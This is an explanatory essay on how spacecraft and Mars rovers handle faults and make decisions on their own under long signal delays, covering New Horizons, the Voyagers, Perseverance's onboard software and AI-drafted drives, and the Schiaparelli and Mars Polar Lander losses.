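The team had less than three days to recover before the flyby sequence was due to start. A signal's round trip took about nine hours, so they had time for at most seven exchanges if each depended on the reply to the last. Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist, decided to give up the remaining observations before July 7 so that the team could concentrate on loading and checking the sequence. New Horizons lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from July 4 to the end of the close approach, or 6 percent. Safe mode had stopped the observations, but much of the loss came from Stern's decision not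 to resume them sooner. The lost observations included 16 camera images, three of which were for navigation, and four color observations. All 30 would have been made from millions of kilometers away, and none was required for the mission's main goals.

### Why the flyby would not stop

The same response during the flyby could have ruined the mission, because New Horizons could not turn around and try again. It passed Pluto at about 14 kilometers per second. In the nine hours a signal needed for the round trip, the spacecraft would have travelled some 450,000 kilometers, farther than the distance from Earth to the Moon, not counting the time needed to diagnose the fault.

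For the flyby, engineers therefore replaced safe mode with encounter mode. If the computer failed, it would restart and rejoin the command sequence in about seven minutes, without waiting for Earth. The planners scheduled each of the most important observations more than once, at least seven minutes apart, so that a single restart could not prevent every attempt.

Fountain said that a safe mode like the one on July 4 could not occur in encounter mode. The software's rules did prevent it, but a restart would not have fixed a broken camera, and a recurring fault could have caused repeated restarts. The team also avoided the known trigger by writing nothing more to the computer's permanent memory during the flyby.

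New Horizons still had to survive after it passed Pluto. Stern expected 99 percent of the data to be still on board when the nine-day sequence ended, so if the spacecraft had failed then, most of the data would have been lost. Once the close observations were over, the right response to a fault was again a cautious one, because delaying the data was much less serious than losing them.

### A command that turned Voyager 2 away

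On July 21, 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. Voyager 2 was 19.9 billion kilometers away, so the center of its radio beam missed Earth by almost 700 million kilometers, more than four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. The probe could no longer send data or receive ordinary commands, so controllers could not correct the error in the usual way.

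Around August 1 the team detected Voyager 2's carrier signal, the steady radio tone that normally carries its data. The tone was too faint for any data, but it showed that the spacecraft was still working. The team then used a large antenna near Canberra, Australia, to send a much stronger command, which NASA called a "shout", to turn the probe's antenna back toward Earth. NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update Voyager 2 Communications Pause* warned beforehand that the command might not work. The command had a better chance than the two-degree error suggests, because Voyager 2 receives commands at a lower frequency than it uses to send data, and a dish picks up lower frequencies from a wider range of directions.

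The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and controllers waited 37 hours to find out whether it had worked. NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) reports that they had regained full communications by August 4, two weeks after the mistake.

Voyager 2 would probably have pointed its antenna back at Earth without the shout. It is programmed to reset its orientation at intervals, and Aviation Week's *NASA's Voyager 2 Resumes Communications* gives October 15 as the date of the next reset, 72 days after the shout restored contact. These resets follow a schedule, whereas a command-loss timer depends on how long Earth has been silent. They also don't require a monitor to recognize the fault, which was useful because the antenna was pointing where the commands had sent it. Since Voyager 2 was stable and on course, the team could try the shout knowing that they had a second chance in October.

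### Rewriting Voyager 1 from Earth

Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data on November 14, 2023, though it still transmitted a carrier signal and received commands. The fault was in the flight data subsystem, one of its three onboard computers, which packages science and engineering data for transmission. Fault protection could keep the spacecraft running but could not restore the data.

On March 3, 2024, the team noticed that part of Voyager 1's signal differed from the rest, as NASA (2024) reported. An engineer decoded it and found a copy of the computer's entire memory. The team compared this with a copy from before the failure and traced the problem to a single chip that held some of the computer's software. Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026) reports that the computer lost about 3 percent of its memory.

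The team could not repair the chip, so they moved the software to other parts of the memory. Because no free space was large enough for all of it, they had to divide the code into pieces, make the pieces work together and correct every reference to the old locations. The command took 22.5 hours to arrive, and on April 20 the team received readable engineering data for the first time in five months. Voyager 1 returned to normal science operations in June.

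For each spacecraft, the table compares the time without normal operation with the round-trip signal time. For the memory failure, the time without normal operation is counted until the first readable data.

| Incident | Duration | Round-trip time | Duration in round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Horizons overload, July 2015 | 71 h | 9 h | 8 |
| Voyager 2 antenna, July 2023 | 14 days | 37 h | 9 |
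| Voyager 1 memory, November 2023 | 158 days | 45 h | 84 |
| Voyager 1 heater command, October 2024 | 31 days | 46 h | 16 |
| Voyager 1 silence, October 2026 | 48 h | 48 h | 1 |

The memory repair took as long as 84 signal round trips, but most of that time went on human work rather than waiting for signals. NASA explained that the team needed time to understand how each new command would affect the old spacecraft, to avoid unintended consequences. Distance added to this work indirectly, because engineers have good reason to spend weeks preparing a test when it takes two days and a mistake can be permanent.

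The last row of the table covers a temporary loss of contact with Voyager 1. Antennas on Earth could not detect the spacecraft at two scheduled contacts on October 18 and 19, 2026. The signal returned on October 20, before the team had sent any commands to deal with the problem. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, one group of thrusters had gone offline and their backups had turned on, as fault protection directs when the computers detect a problem with the active thrusters. JPL had not yet established why contact was lost. Even if controllers had sent a command at the first missed contact, they could not have seen its effect until about October 20.

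On November 14, four days before Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day, the team discovered that it had again stopped sending science and engineering data. Its carrier signal still arrives. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, this shows that the transmitter works and that another computer is keeping the antenna pointed at Earth. NASA again suspects the data computer and is investigating a possible link to the October silence. It was still diagnosing the fault on November 27 (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*).

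If Voyager 1 resumes sending science data, the data will come from two instruments, a magnetometer and a plasma wave detector. Voyager 2 has three working instruments, according to Jagran Josh's *Why did NASA Voyager 1 Spacecraft Stop Sending Science Data* (2026). Both probes lose about four watts of power a year, so their teams have to keep turning equipment off.

### When waiting costs too much

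The decision to stop or continue after a fault can be written as a comparison. Let L be the share of a mission's remaining value that stopping would lose, and let p be the added risk that continuing destroys the spacecraft and everything it could still deliver. Continuing is better, on average, when

L > p

Suppose the observations that New Horizons gave up in early July were worth 1 percent of the mission. Continuing would then have made sense only if it added less than 1 percent to the risk of losing the mission, and nobody could have been sure of that before the diagnosis. At closest approach, stopping could have lost most of the mission's value, so continuing was better even at considerable risk. People made this comparison in advance, since the onboard software could not, and chose the dates on which each rule would apply.

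Waiting can set a mission back even far from any planet. The engine on NASA's Dawn probe pushed very gently for months at a time, so an interruption put the probe behind on its whole route. Amini and colleagues report that four days without thrust delayed its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres by 26 days, and that seven days could have delayed it by about 50, roughly a week for each day lost. During a landing, a spacecraft has no stable state in which to wait.

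For such missions, Amini and colleagues want fault protection that restores a spacecraft to working order without help from Earth. Their examples include a flyby of Jupiter's moon Europa, where radiation could reset a component just when the instruments were needed, and a proposed Mercury lander that would go six weeks without contact. They argue for investment in autonomy, and most of them work at NASA centers that develop it. They make a good case that stopping could ruin some missions. It is less clear that software could diagnose an unfamiliar fault. New Horizons was ready to restart a computer and rejoin its schedule, but that requires no diagnosis.

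Returning decisions to people also has risks. Commands from Earth set off the New Horizons overload, Voyager 2's loss of contact and Voyager 1's change of transmitters. A spacecraft can reject a command that was garbled on the way, but a mistaken command that arrives intact looks the same as a correct one. Engineers could have disabled Voyager 1 over the same link they used to rewrite its memory. The company AstroForge planned a spacecraft that would take no commands from Earth, which would have avoided this danger but ruled out such a repair.

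The Voyager team reduces the danger of a mistake by testing some commands first on the probe that can better tolerate one. In 2026 the team wanted to switch each spacecraft from three powered devices to alternatives that used less power. All three had to change at once to keep the probe warm enough. The team started with Voyager 2, which NASA considered the safer test because it had more power to spare and was closer to Earth. They made the same change on Voyager 1 about six weeks later.

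Automatic resets offer some protection when a command goes wrong, unless the command also changed the reset. Engineers could make a reset impossible to change from Earth, but then they could not correct a mistake in it.

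## Perseverance: a rover that plans, drives and picks targets on Mars

NASA's Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021, makes many decisions on its own. Unlike a probe flying past Pluto, a parked rover can usually wait for instructions from Earth, but waiting would use up much of Perseverance's working day. The rover steers around obstacles, picks some of the rocks it measures and rearranges its schedule. In February 2026 it also began to work out its position on a map. People on Earth choose where it goes and what it studies.

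### From one plan to the next

The rover sends most of its data to Earth through orbiters around Mars. Engineers at JPL check that the last commands ran correctly and that the rover is healthy, while scientists decide what they want next. Planners then place the activities on a timeline, check them against rules that protect the rover, and turn them into commands. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) describe this process in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*. The Deep Space Network sends the commands to Mars, where an orbiter can relay them to the rover.

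The rover then works alone. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes a typical day in which the rover examines nearby rocks, drives, photographs its new surroundings, sends the results to a passing orbiter and sleeps. A Martian day, or sol, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day.

Writing a plan takes 6.5 hours on average (Waldram 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). That is almost nine times the longest signal round trip. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien 2025) presents two years of results, which include 384 plans covering 656 sols, or 1.7 sols per plan. The rover has therefore often started a second day's work before anyone has used the first day's results to write a new plan.

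Four programs make decisions on board during that time. AutoNav drives, AEGIS picks rock targets, the On Board Planner schedules activities, and Mars Global Localization finds the rover's position.

| Program | What people set | What the rover may choose | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNav | Waypoints, keep-out zones, limits on tilt and slip | The path between waypoints | No safe path, a limit exceeded, low battery, a time cutoff |
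| AEGIS | The kind of rock they want | Which rock to measure | The instrument's range, the time allowed |
| On Board Planner | Activities, permitted times, energy reserve | When activities run, and whether optional ones run | Battery floor, time cutoffs, fault protection |
| Global Localization | The map, and how closely repeated results must agree | Its estimate of its own position | Results that disagree |

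### AutoNav: driving between waypoints

Engineers called rover planners plan each drive by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, and drawing keep-out zones around places the rover must not enter. AutoNav has to find a route from each waypoint to the next.

It starts with two cameras that photograph the same ground side by side. A nearby rock shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and the size of the shift gives the distance:

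Z = f · B / s

Z is the distance to the rock, B is the distance between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels, and s is the shift in pixels. A small error in s matters more when s is small, so the error in Z grows with the square of the distance. At 20 meters it is four times as large as at 10 meters. The rover therefore keeps taking pictures as it drives. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), it measures 600,000 points with every look, compared with 20 for Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover.

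The software turns these points into a map of heights and plots many possible paths across it. It gives each path a score, which rises with rough ground and with the distance that would remain to the waypoint. Starting with the lowest score, it calculates the worst case for the rover's body and wheels on each path, including how far the rover could tilt and whether a rock could strike its underside. The rover drives a short way along the first path that stays within the limits, then repeats the process with new images. If no path stays within the limits, the rover stops.

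Wheels can spin in sand, so counting their turns doesn't show how far the rover has moved. Perseverance uses visual odometry, which tracks features of the ground from one image to the next. The software compares the two distances to calculate slip:

slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels turned)

In a sandy area called Midtoya, slip exceeded 94 percent, so turning the wheels far enough to travel a meter moved the rover less than six centimeters. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock there.

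By October 11, 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometers, farther than any other vehicle on another world. JPL states that the rover used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 percent of that distance, compared with about 5 percent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, also call more than 90 percent of the driving autonomous, but their breakdown of the first 42.3 kilometers shows that the rover was free to steer around obstacles for only 75 percent. For another 23 percent, it exactly followed a path sent from Earth. The higher figure probably includes drives in which the rover mapped hazards but was commanded to keep to the path. The 75 percent figure is therefore a better measure of how much steering people handed over.

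Perseverance averaged 93 meters per hour when AutoNav could steer it around obstacles and 82 when it followed a fixed path. This comparison somewhat overstates AutoNav's advantage, because planners often took over on the most difficult ground. The rover drove farthest in a single day on June 19, 2025, when it covered 411.7 meters and steered itself for 403 of them.

People also decide how cautious AutoNav should be. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav's tilt limit was 16 degrees, based on a test rover's performance in pure sand. That limit was adequate on the crater floor, but the slopes and rocks ahead prevented any AutoNav driving for two months in spring 2024. Engineers simulated the effect of looser limits, then changed settings, command sequences and parts of the software. The rover later used AutoNav on slopes steeper than 20 degrees.

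Sometimes planners switch off a safeguard. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 meters of ground so featureless that visual odometry repeatedly failed, which stopped the drives on two sols. This stretch accounts for 42 percent of the mission's visual odometry failures up to December 2025. For the next drive, planners switched off the rule that stopped the rover after such failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 meters. They knew that the ground was firm and that, according to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 meters without moving forward. Visual odometry failed for the first 26 meters of that drive, then recovered on ground with more features. The original rule would have stopped the rover again unnecessarily, but only people who understood both the ground and the rover could tell that in advance.

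### AEGIS: choosing a rock

After a long drive, the rover is surrounded by rocks that nobody has seen up close. If scientists had to pick every target, the rover couldn't measure any of them until the scientists had received its pictures and sent new commands. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover pick some targets itself and measure them in the meantime.

The program searches a camera image for closed outlines that could be rocks. It measures properties such as the size, shape and brightness of each, discards those outside the limits scientists have set, and ranks the rest. The rover then aims SuperCam, a laser instrument, at the top-ranked target. The laser vaporizes a tiny spot, and the light from the vapor reveals which elements the rock contains.

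As a simplified example, suppose scientists want pale rocks but also prefer large ones. Rock A scores 0.9 for brightness and 0.3 for size, while rock B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If brightness counts for 80 percent of the total, A wins by 0.78 to 0.64. If both properties count equally, B wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The weights scientists set determine which rock the rover picks, even though the scientists have seen neither rock.

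Opportunity began using AEGIS in 2010, 13 years before Perseverance began using the On Board Planner. One plausible reason for the gap is that a poor choice of rock can waste one measurement, while a scheduler affects everything the rover does that day.

The best-known accuracy figure for AEGIS comes from Curiosity, which has used the program since 2016. Francis and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2017 that AEGIS selected the most desired kind of material more than 93 percent of the time over 2.5 kilometers of new terrain, compared with the about 24 percent they would have expected without intelligent targeting. The team that ran the program calculated the figure, which measures how well AEGIS followed the scientists' criteria. It does not show how often AEGIS passed over a rock that would have interested scientists for a reason they had not thought of. The figure is also only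 a rough guide to Perseverance, which works in a different crater with a different instrument.

### On Board Planner: rearranging the day

Rover teams used to give every activity a fixed start time. Because they could not predict exactly how long each activity would take, they allowed extra time. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) cites earlier data in which activities took on average 28 percent less time than predicted. If three activities are each scheduled for an hour and each takes 28 percent less, the rover spends about 50 minutes awake with nothing to do. This also wastes energy. Perseverance uses more power when awake than its plutonium generator produces, so it has to sleep to recharge its battery.

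The On Board Planner took over scheduling the rover's activities on October 5, 2023. NASA had let software plan a spacecraft's activities before, including for two days in 1999, but never on another planet. The planner builds a new schedule about once an hour, and also when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between five and 55 new schedules per sol, with an average of about 16.

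The planner builds a schedule by placing activities one at a time and checking whether each fits the available time and energy. It also has to plan for heating, since motors and instruments must be warm before they can work. An activity moved to the cold early morning needs longer heating and more energy, while two activities that use the same warm part can share the heating. The planner does not go back to change earlier placements, so it can miss a better schedule, but this should let it finish within 30 seconds on a processor with about one-fiftieth of the computing power of a modern phone. Between runs, a simpler routine checks once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to start late.

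People limit this freedom in several ways. Scientists decide what each activity does and when it may happen. Drives must finish by a set time, and planning rules don't allow them to take the battery below 40 percent. If the charge falls too low during a drive, the command sequence can end it early. Scientists can also mark an activity as optional, so the planner adds it only if there is enough time and energy left. JPL left several software features permanently switched off because their benefit did not justify the effort of testing and using them.

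The team gave the planner control gradually. In the first trial on Mars, in 2023, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities that moved nothing. The second trial added sleeping, heating and communication, and in the third the planner did real work for a full sol. When regular use began, the planner could move activities earlier or later but had to keep their order. The team let it reorder activities and add optional ones only after operators had come to trust it.

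The practical reason for this caution was that a planner that revises its schedule 16 times a day can produce far more outcomes than anyone can test. A command sequence either runs as written or stops, and engineers can test it as a whole. Reich and Chien's team tested the planner's abilities separately in 182 cases and also used converted versions of plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars. They dropped a planned campaign of randomized simulations because they had some 500 sols of real data, but noted that these simulations would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

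The tests produced 59 problem reports. In the first 16 months of operation, 25 of the mission's 159 reports of unexpected behavior concerned the new planning system, including its tools on Earth. Six of these involved failed activities. According to Waldram, the team found far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover, and none forced the team to return to fixed start times.

The planner's benefit is harder to measure. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), who worked on the planner, write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that it has cut idle time significantly. An informal analysis that Chien presented in 2025 found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully over more than 300 sols, adding about 7.7 percent to the rest of the rover's activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported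 that a paper had found a rise of more than 10 percent in science productivity.

The higher figure is plausible, since optional activities are only part of the benefit. Chien places more value on the extra energy the rover has at the end of many days, which lets it skip some of the days it would otherwise spend recharging. But any comparison with the years before October 2023 is uncertain, because the rover has since moved to different terrain and its team has changed. Some of the saved energy also goes to waste, because planners on Earth still tend to underestimate the battery's charge and schedule too little work, and a full battery cannot store the surplus.

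The planner's effect is easier to see in individual observations. It once moved the filming of dust devils, small whirlwinds that lift dust, two hours earlier, and a scientist found the new time better for seeing them. In July 2024, Perseverance drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, a rock that contains possible signs of ancient life. Scientists had chosen the rock, and the planner decided only when the drilling and the other activities in the plan would start.

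### The drives of December 2025

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 meters along waypoints proposed by Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ran on Earth. Claude analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). It wrote the waypoints in the same format that human planners use, as Buntz (2026) reported in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. Engineers revised the waypoints, then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 values before sending anything to Mars.

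ScienceAlert reported that the rover travelled 456 meters "without human control". Nobody steered it during the drives, but that is true of every Perseverance drive. Mars was 362 million kilometers away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so a radio signal took 40 minutes to make the round trip. (ScienceAlert's figure of 25 minutes fits the average distance.) During the second drive, which lasted two and a half hours, the rover would have gone another 66 meters before an engineer could stop it, even with live pictures and an instant reaction. People controlled the rover before the drive by deciding where it should go, changing the waypoints and approving the commands.

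Kuthunur wrote in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* that AI had "fully planned" the drives without manual input. JPL's announcement encouraged this reading by describing the route as created "without the input of human route planners". That description can apply only to the first draft, which engineers corrected before the rover followed it. The successful drives are therefore limited evidence of the draft's quality.

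AutoNav was a further safeguard because it can leave the planned route when it detects a hazard, according to Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*. JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. The simulation could confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's software, but it could not guarantee how the sand would behave.

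The model did some of the planners' work on Earth, where signal delay has no effect, so the demonstration gave the rover no new authority. Engineers estimate that using the model this way could halve the time needed to plan a route. That would help a team that spends 6.5 hours on each plan, though route planning is only part of the work and two drives are a small test.

### Global Localization: finding its own position

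Keep-out zones protect the rover only if its position estimate is accurate. Each visual odometry measurement adds a small error to that estimate. If the total error grows by 2 percent of the distance driven, the rover could be 2 meters from its estimated position after 100 meters and 20 meters from it after a kilometer. It would have to stay that much farther from every zone, until no safe route remained. People used to correct the estimate by comparing the rover's pictures with orbital images, but the rover had to wait for the pictures to reach Earth and the correction to come back.

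Mars Global Localization does the comparison on board. The rover takes five pairs of stereo images, and the software converts them into a view from above. It then looks for where this view best fits an orbital map that engineers sent in advance. The main computers would need hours for this, so the rover uses a faster commercial processor that originally supported Ingenuity, the small helicopter it brought to Mars.

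That processor has no special protection against radiation, and its memory has become unreliable. Engineers noticed the problem when repeated calculations from the same images gave positions less than a millimeter apart instead of identical ones. They found at least 46 memory cells that could lose their contents within seconds and wrote software to avoid them. The rover also runs each calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimeters.

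The full procedure first succeeded on February 2, 2026, after a 159-meter drive. The first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical results, and the rover adopted the new position. Two weeks later, the procedure succeeded again with only two runs. By October, according to Maimone, the rover's newest software could check its position against orbital maps during a drive.

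Agreement between runs protects against random memory errors but not against a mistaken match. If two patches of ground look alike from above, the same program could choose the wrong one twice and get identical results. This error could be worse than an ordinary wrong turn, because the rover would misjudge its position relative to every keep-out zone that people had drawn, and they rely on those zones to limit everything else it does on its own.

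### Rocks, safe stops and human review

Perseverance is allowed to do so much on its own partly because its mistakes usually do little harm. If AEGIS picks a dull rock, scientists lose a measurement. If AutoNav stops unnecessarily, they lose part of a day's drive. In July 2025, scientists wanted to grind the surface of a rock so small that it was likely to move. The engineers discussed whether this could damage the rover, concluded that it could only cause a stop, and went ahead. The rock slid across the ground until a force limit halted the arm, but by then the tool had cut deep enough for the instruments to be useful.

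A rover can also stay stopped safely for much longer than a signal delay. On January 8, 2025, wildfires near Los Angeles forced JPL to close, and the mission suspended operations for 12 days. A rover can still stop in the wrong place, as Spirit did in 2009 when it got stuck in soft sand. It could not free itself and eventually lost power. Perseverance's slip limits are meant to stop it before it digs itself in, and its generator, unlike Spirit's solar panels, does not need sunlight.

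Engineers review what the rover did before they write the next plan, but the On Board Planner makes this harder. When activities had fixed start times, engineers could compare the results with a single prediction. Now the same plan can correctly produce very different schedules. Castano and colleagues warn that a failing part can also go unnoticed because the planner works around it. If a heater weakens, for example, the planner might start it earlier, and the day's work would still get done. Engineers therefore have to check the rover's condition as well as which activities it completed. They can also rerun the planner's code on Earth, using the conditions the rover recorded, to trace why it chose a particular schedule.

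This work requires experienced people. Onboard autonomy can reduce the number of commands they have to write, but they still have to find out what happened. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 members left the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill, a loss that Maimone and colleagues put at 53 percent. Because of budget cuts, JPL could replace only 40 percent of them.

Around each solar conjunction, the Sun disrupts the radio link, and operators on Earth cannot intervene in time to help. During these periods, which are the rover's longest without help from Earth, the mission switches off the On Board Planner and returns to fixed start times, leaving the rover with the least freedom over its schedule.

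## Landing on Mars and the Moon without help from Earth

Unlike a rover, which can stay parked through solar conjunction, a lander cannot pause once it has started its descent. A capsule enters the Martian atmosphere at about 19,500 kilometers per hour and reaches the ground about seven minutes later. Engineers must decide beforehand how the software should respond to every situation they can foresee during the descent.

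### Perseverance's descent

When Perseverance landed on February 18, 2021, a signal took 11 minutes 22 seconds to travel from Mars to Earth. The table combines that delay with the timeline that JPL published before the landing.

| Time after entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The capsule enters the atmosphere |
| 1 min 15 s | The heat shield reaches about 1,300 °C, its peak temperature |
| 4 min | The parachute opens 11 km up, at 1,512 km/h |
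| 4 min 20 s | The heat shield drops away and uncovers the radar and camera |
| About 6 min | The lander leaves its parachute 2.1 km up and descends on rockets |
| About 7 min | The rover touches down |
| 11 min 22 s | Controllers learn that the capsule has entered the atmosphere |
| About 18 min | Controllers learn that the rover has landed |
| 22 min 44 s | The earliest possible reply to the first signal reaches Mars |

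By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, Perseverance had already been on the ground for about four minutes. Any reply would have reached it nearly 16 minutes after the landing. Engineers therefore had to store every command on board in advance, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021).

Controllers also needed a relay to follow the landing to the end. Jezero Crater was out of Earth's direct view at that time of day, so the capsule's direct signal would end about a minute before touchdown. NASA had timed the arrival so that an orbiter would pass overhead and forward detailed data. These data could not help Perseverance land, but they could have shown engineers what went wrong if it had crashed.

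Perseverance's software first determined when to open the parachute. Earlier missions opened it at a set speed, regardless of the capsule's position. Perseverance's software used the distance to the target, and would open the parachute early if the capsule was going to overshoot and late if it was going to fall short. According to NASA's *Zeroing in on the Target*, this reduced the likely landing area to an ellipse of 7.7 by 6.6 kilometers, about a tenth the size of Curiosity's.

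That ellipse still contained cliffs, dunes and boulders. An engineer told the Caltech Heritage Project that earlier landers came down without vision, wherever the system dropped them. Perseverance used terrain-relative navigation, which compares pictures of the ground with a stored map to find the lander's position, then steers it toward a safe spot.

### Matching the ground to a map

The software takes a small patch of the map and slides it across the camera image to find where it fits best. A standard score for the fit is

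C = Σab / √(Σa² · Σb²)

Here a is the brightness of each pixel in the map patch and b is the brightness of the matching pixel in the image, each minus the average brightness of its patch. A perfect match scores one, and unrelated patches score about zero. Making the whole image brighter or darker doesn't change the score, but shadows that fall in a different direction can lower it.

Each match gives the direction from the camera to a point with known coordinates. The software can calculate the camera's position from several such directions, much as a hiker finds a position from compass bearings to several peaks. Perseverance's system used three images in its first five seconds to get a rough position, then refined it with a new image every second. It had to locate the lander to within about 40 meters in less than ten seconds.

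A second program then chose a safe landing spot from an onboard map, within the region the lander could still reach, as Dutta describes in *Mars 2020 Perseverance Edl Gnc Safe Target Selection Reconstruction*. The lander could shift its touchdown point by up to 600 meters. People had made the map years earlier, on a base that the US Geological Survey assembled from orbital images. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* notes that some of the hazards on the map were "inferred" rather than seen. The software did not search for rocks during the descent, so it could not have avoided a boulder missing from the map.

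JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* reports that Perseverance landed within 5 meters of its target, against a requirement of 60 meters. The software had picked that target about a minute before touchdown. Engineers had expected to land on flat ground in the middle of the ellipse, as Andrew Johnson, who led work on the vision system, explained in Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*. But wind carried the capsule southeast under its parachute, and the software chose the safest place it could reach with the remaining fuel. Large, sharp boulders were still nearby.

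*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) described the new system's connection to the older landing software as one that "does no harm". If the camera had failed to find a match, the lander could still have descended as Curiosity did. This would have been risky at Jezero because much of the ground was dangerous. Planners had at first considered the site too hazardous for any landing.

Engineers could test map matching unusually well on Earth, because a camera over a desert works much as it would over Mars. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists trials with pictures from earlier Mars landings, data from a sounding rocket and flights on a rocket that took off and landed vertically. A helicopter also carried the system 2.6 miles above the California desert. A parachute opening at twice the speed of sound in thin air is much harder to reproduce, and that part of the descent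 caused the loss of a European lander.

### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

The European Space Agency sent Schiaparelli to Mars in 2016 to practice landing there before a later, larger mission. On October 19 it entered the atmosphere as planned, slowed down and opened its parachute. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired the inquiry, reconstructed what happened next almost second by second in its report, *ExoMars 2016*.

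The opening parachute made the lander swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. A sensor measured how fast the lander was turning, and the software added up these measurements to track which way it was pointing. When the swinging briefly exceeded the fastest rate the sensor could measure, the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at that maximum rate.

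Engineers expected the flag to stay on for 15 milliseconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reported that it stayed on for about a second. By then, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or almost upside down. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only about 2.5 degrees.

The swinging soon died down and the lander descended normally, but the error remained. The radar then began to measure the distance to the ground, r, which the software converted into an altitude, h, using the angle θ between the radar's direction and straight down:

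h = r · cos θ

When the radar points down, θ is close to zero and the altitude nearly equals the distance. At 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometers becomes an altitude of −3.6 kilometers.

The software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. Its designers had assumed that the radar would be at fault in any such conflict. But they had also reasoned that landing without radar was impossible, so after five seconds of disagreement the software had to use the radar anyway. It combined a correct distance with a wrong angle, which made the lander appear to be below the height for releasing the parachute. The software released the parachute at 14:46:49 UTC and started the engines two seconds later.

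The rule for stopping the engines added the energy of the lander's height to the energy of its speed. For each kilogram, that is

E = g · h + v² / 2

where g is Mars's gravity, 3.7 meters per second squared, and v is the lander's speed. The engines were to stop when E fell below a set value. At an altitude of minus 3.6 kilometers, the lander would have had to fall at more than 160 meters per second to bring E above zero. The engines stopped after three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed, instead of about 30. Schiaparelli fell for another 34 seconds, with its surface instruments already switching on, and hit the ground at about 150 meters per second.

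The parachute came off about 85 seconds after the sensor's error. A signal took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth that day, so nobody there could have helped. Even at the Moon's distance, controllers would have had only about 82 seconds to notice the wrong angle, work out its cause and send a correction. Specialists who had rehearsed might have managed that if they had been watching for this fault, but nobody had expected it.

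The inquiry found several reasons why tests had missed the fault. The supplier had set the flag differently from what the engineers believed, and nobody measured the setting when the sensor was delivered. On the test bench, engineers could check the sensor's wiring but could not make it respond to simulated motion. The main contractor had written the sensor's mathematical model for the simulations, but the investigators thought the supplier should have written it.

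The engineers' simulations also made the parachute behave too gently, because they left out the way its open area pulses at supersonic speed. These were Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a landing many times with randomly varied conditions. When NASA specialists repeated the work with a better model, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. More runs of the original simulation would not have helped, because every run contained the same mistake. The inquiry recommended deliberately testing the worst combinations of conditions in addition to random ones.

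According to Tolker-Nielsen, the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and then nobody would have found the other weaknesses. A successful landing is therefore limited evidence that the software could handle worse conditions.

### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal in midair

NASA had probably lost a lander to a simpler mistake 17 years earlier. Mars Polar Lander had a sensor in each of its three legs to detect touchdown. The engines were to shut down when the first leg touched the ground, because running them for more than 50 milliseconds longer could tip the lander over. But when the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, the jolt could make the sensors signal a touchdown.

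The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and needed two positive readings in a row. In tests, the false signals usually lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not produce two readings, one of 16 milliseconds had about a 60 percent chance of doing so, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would.

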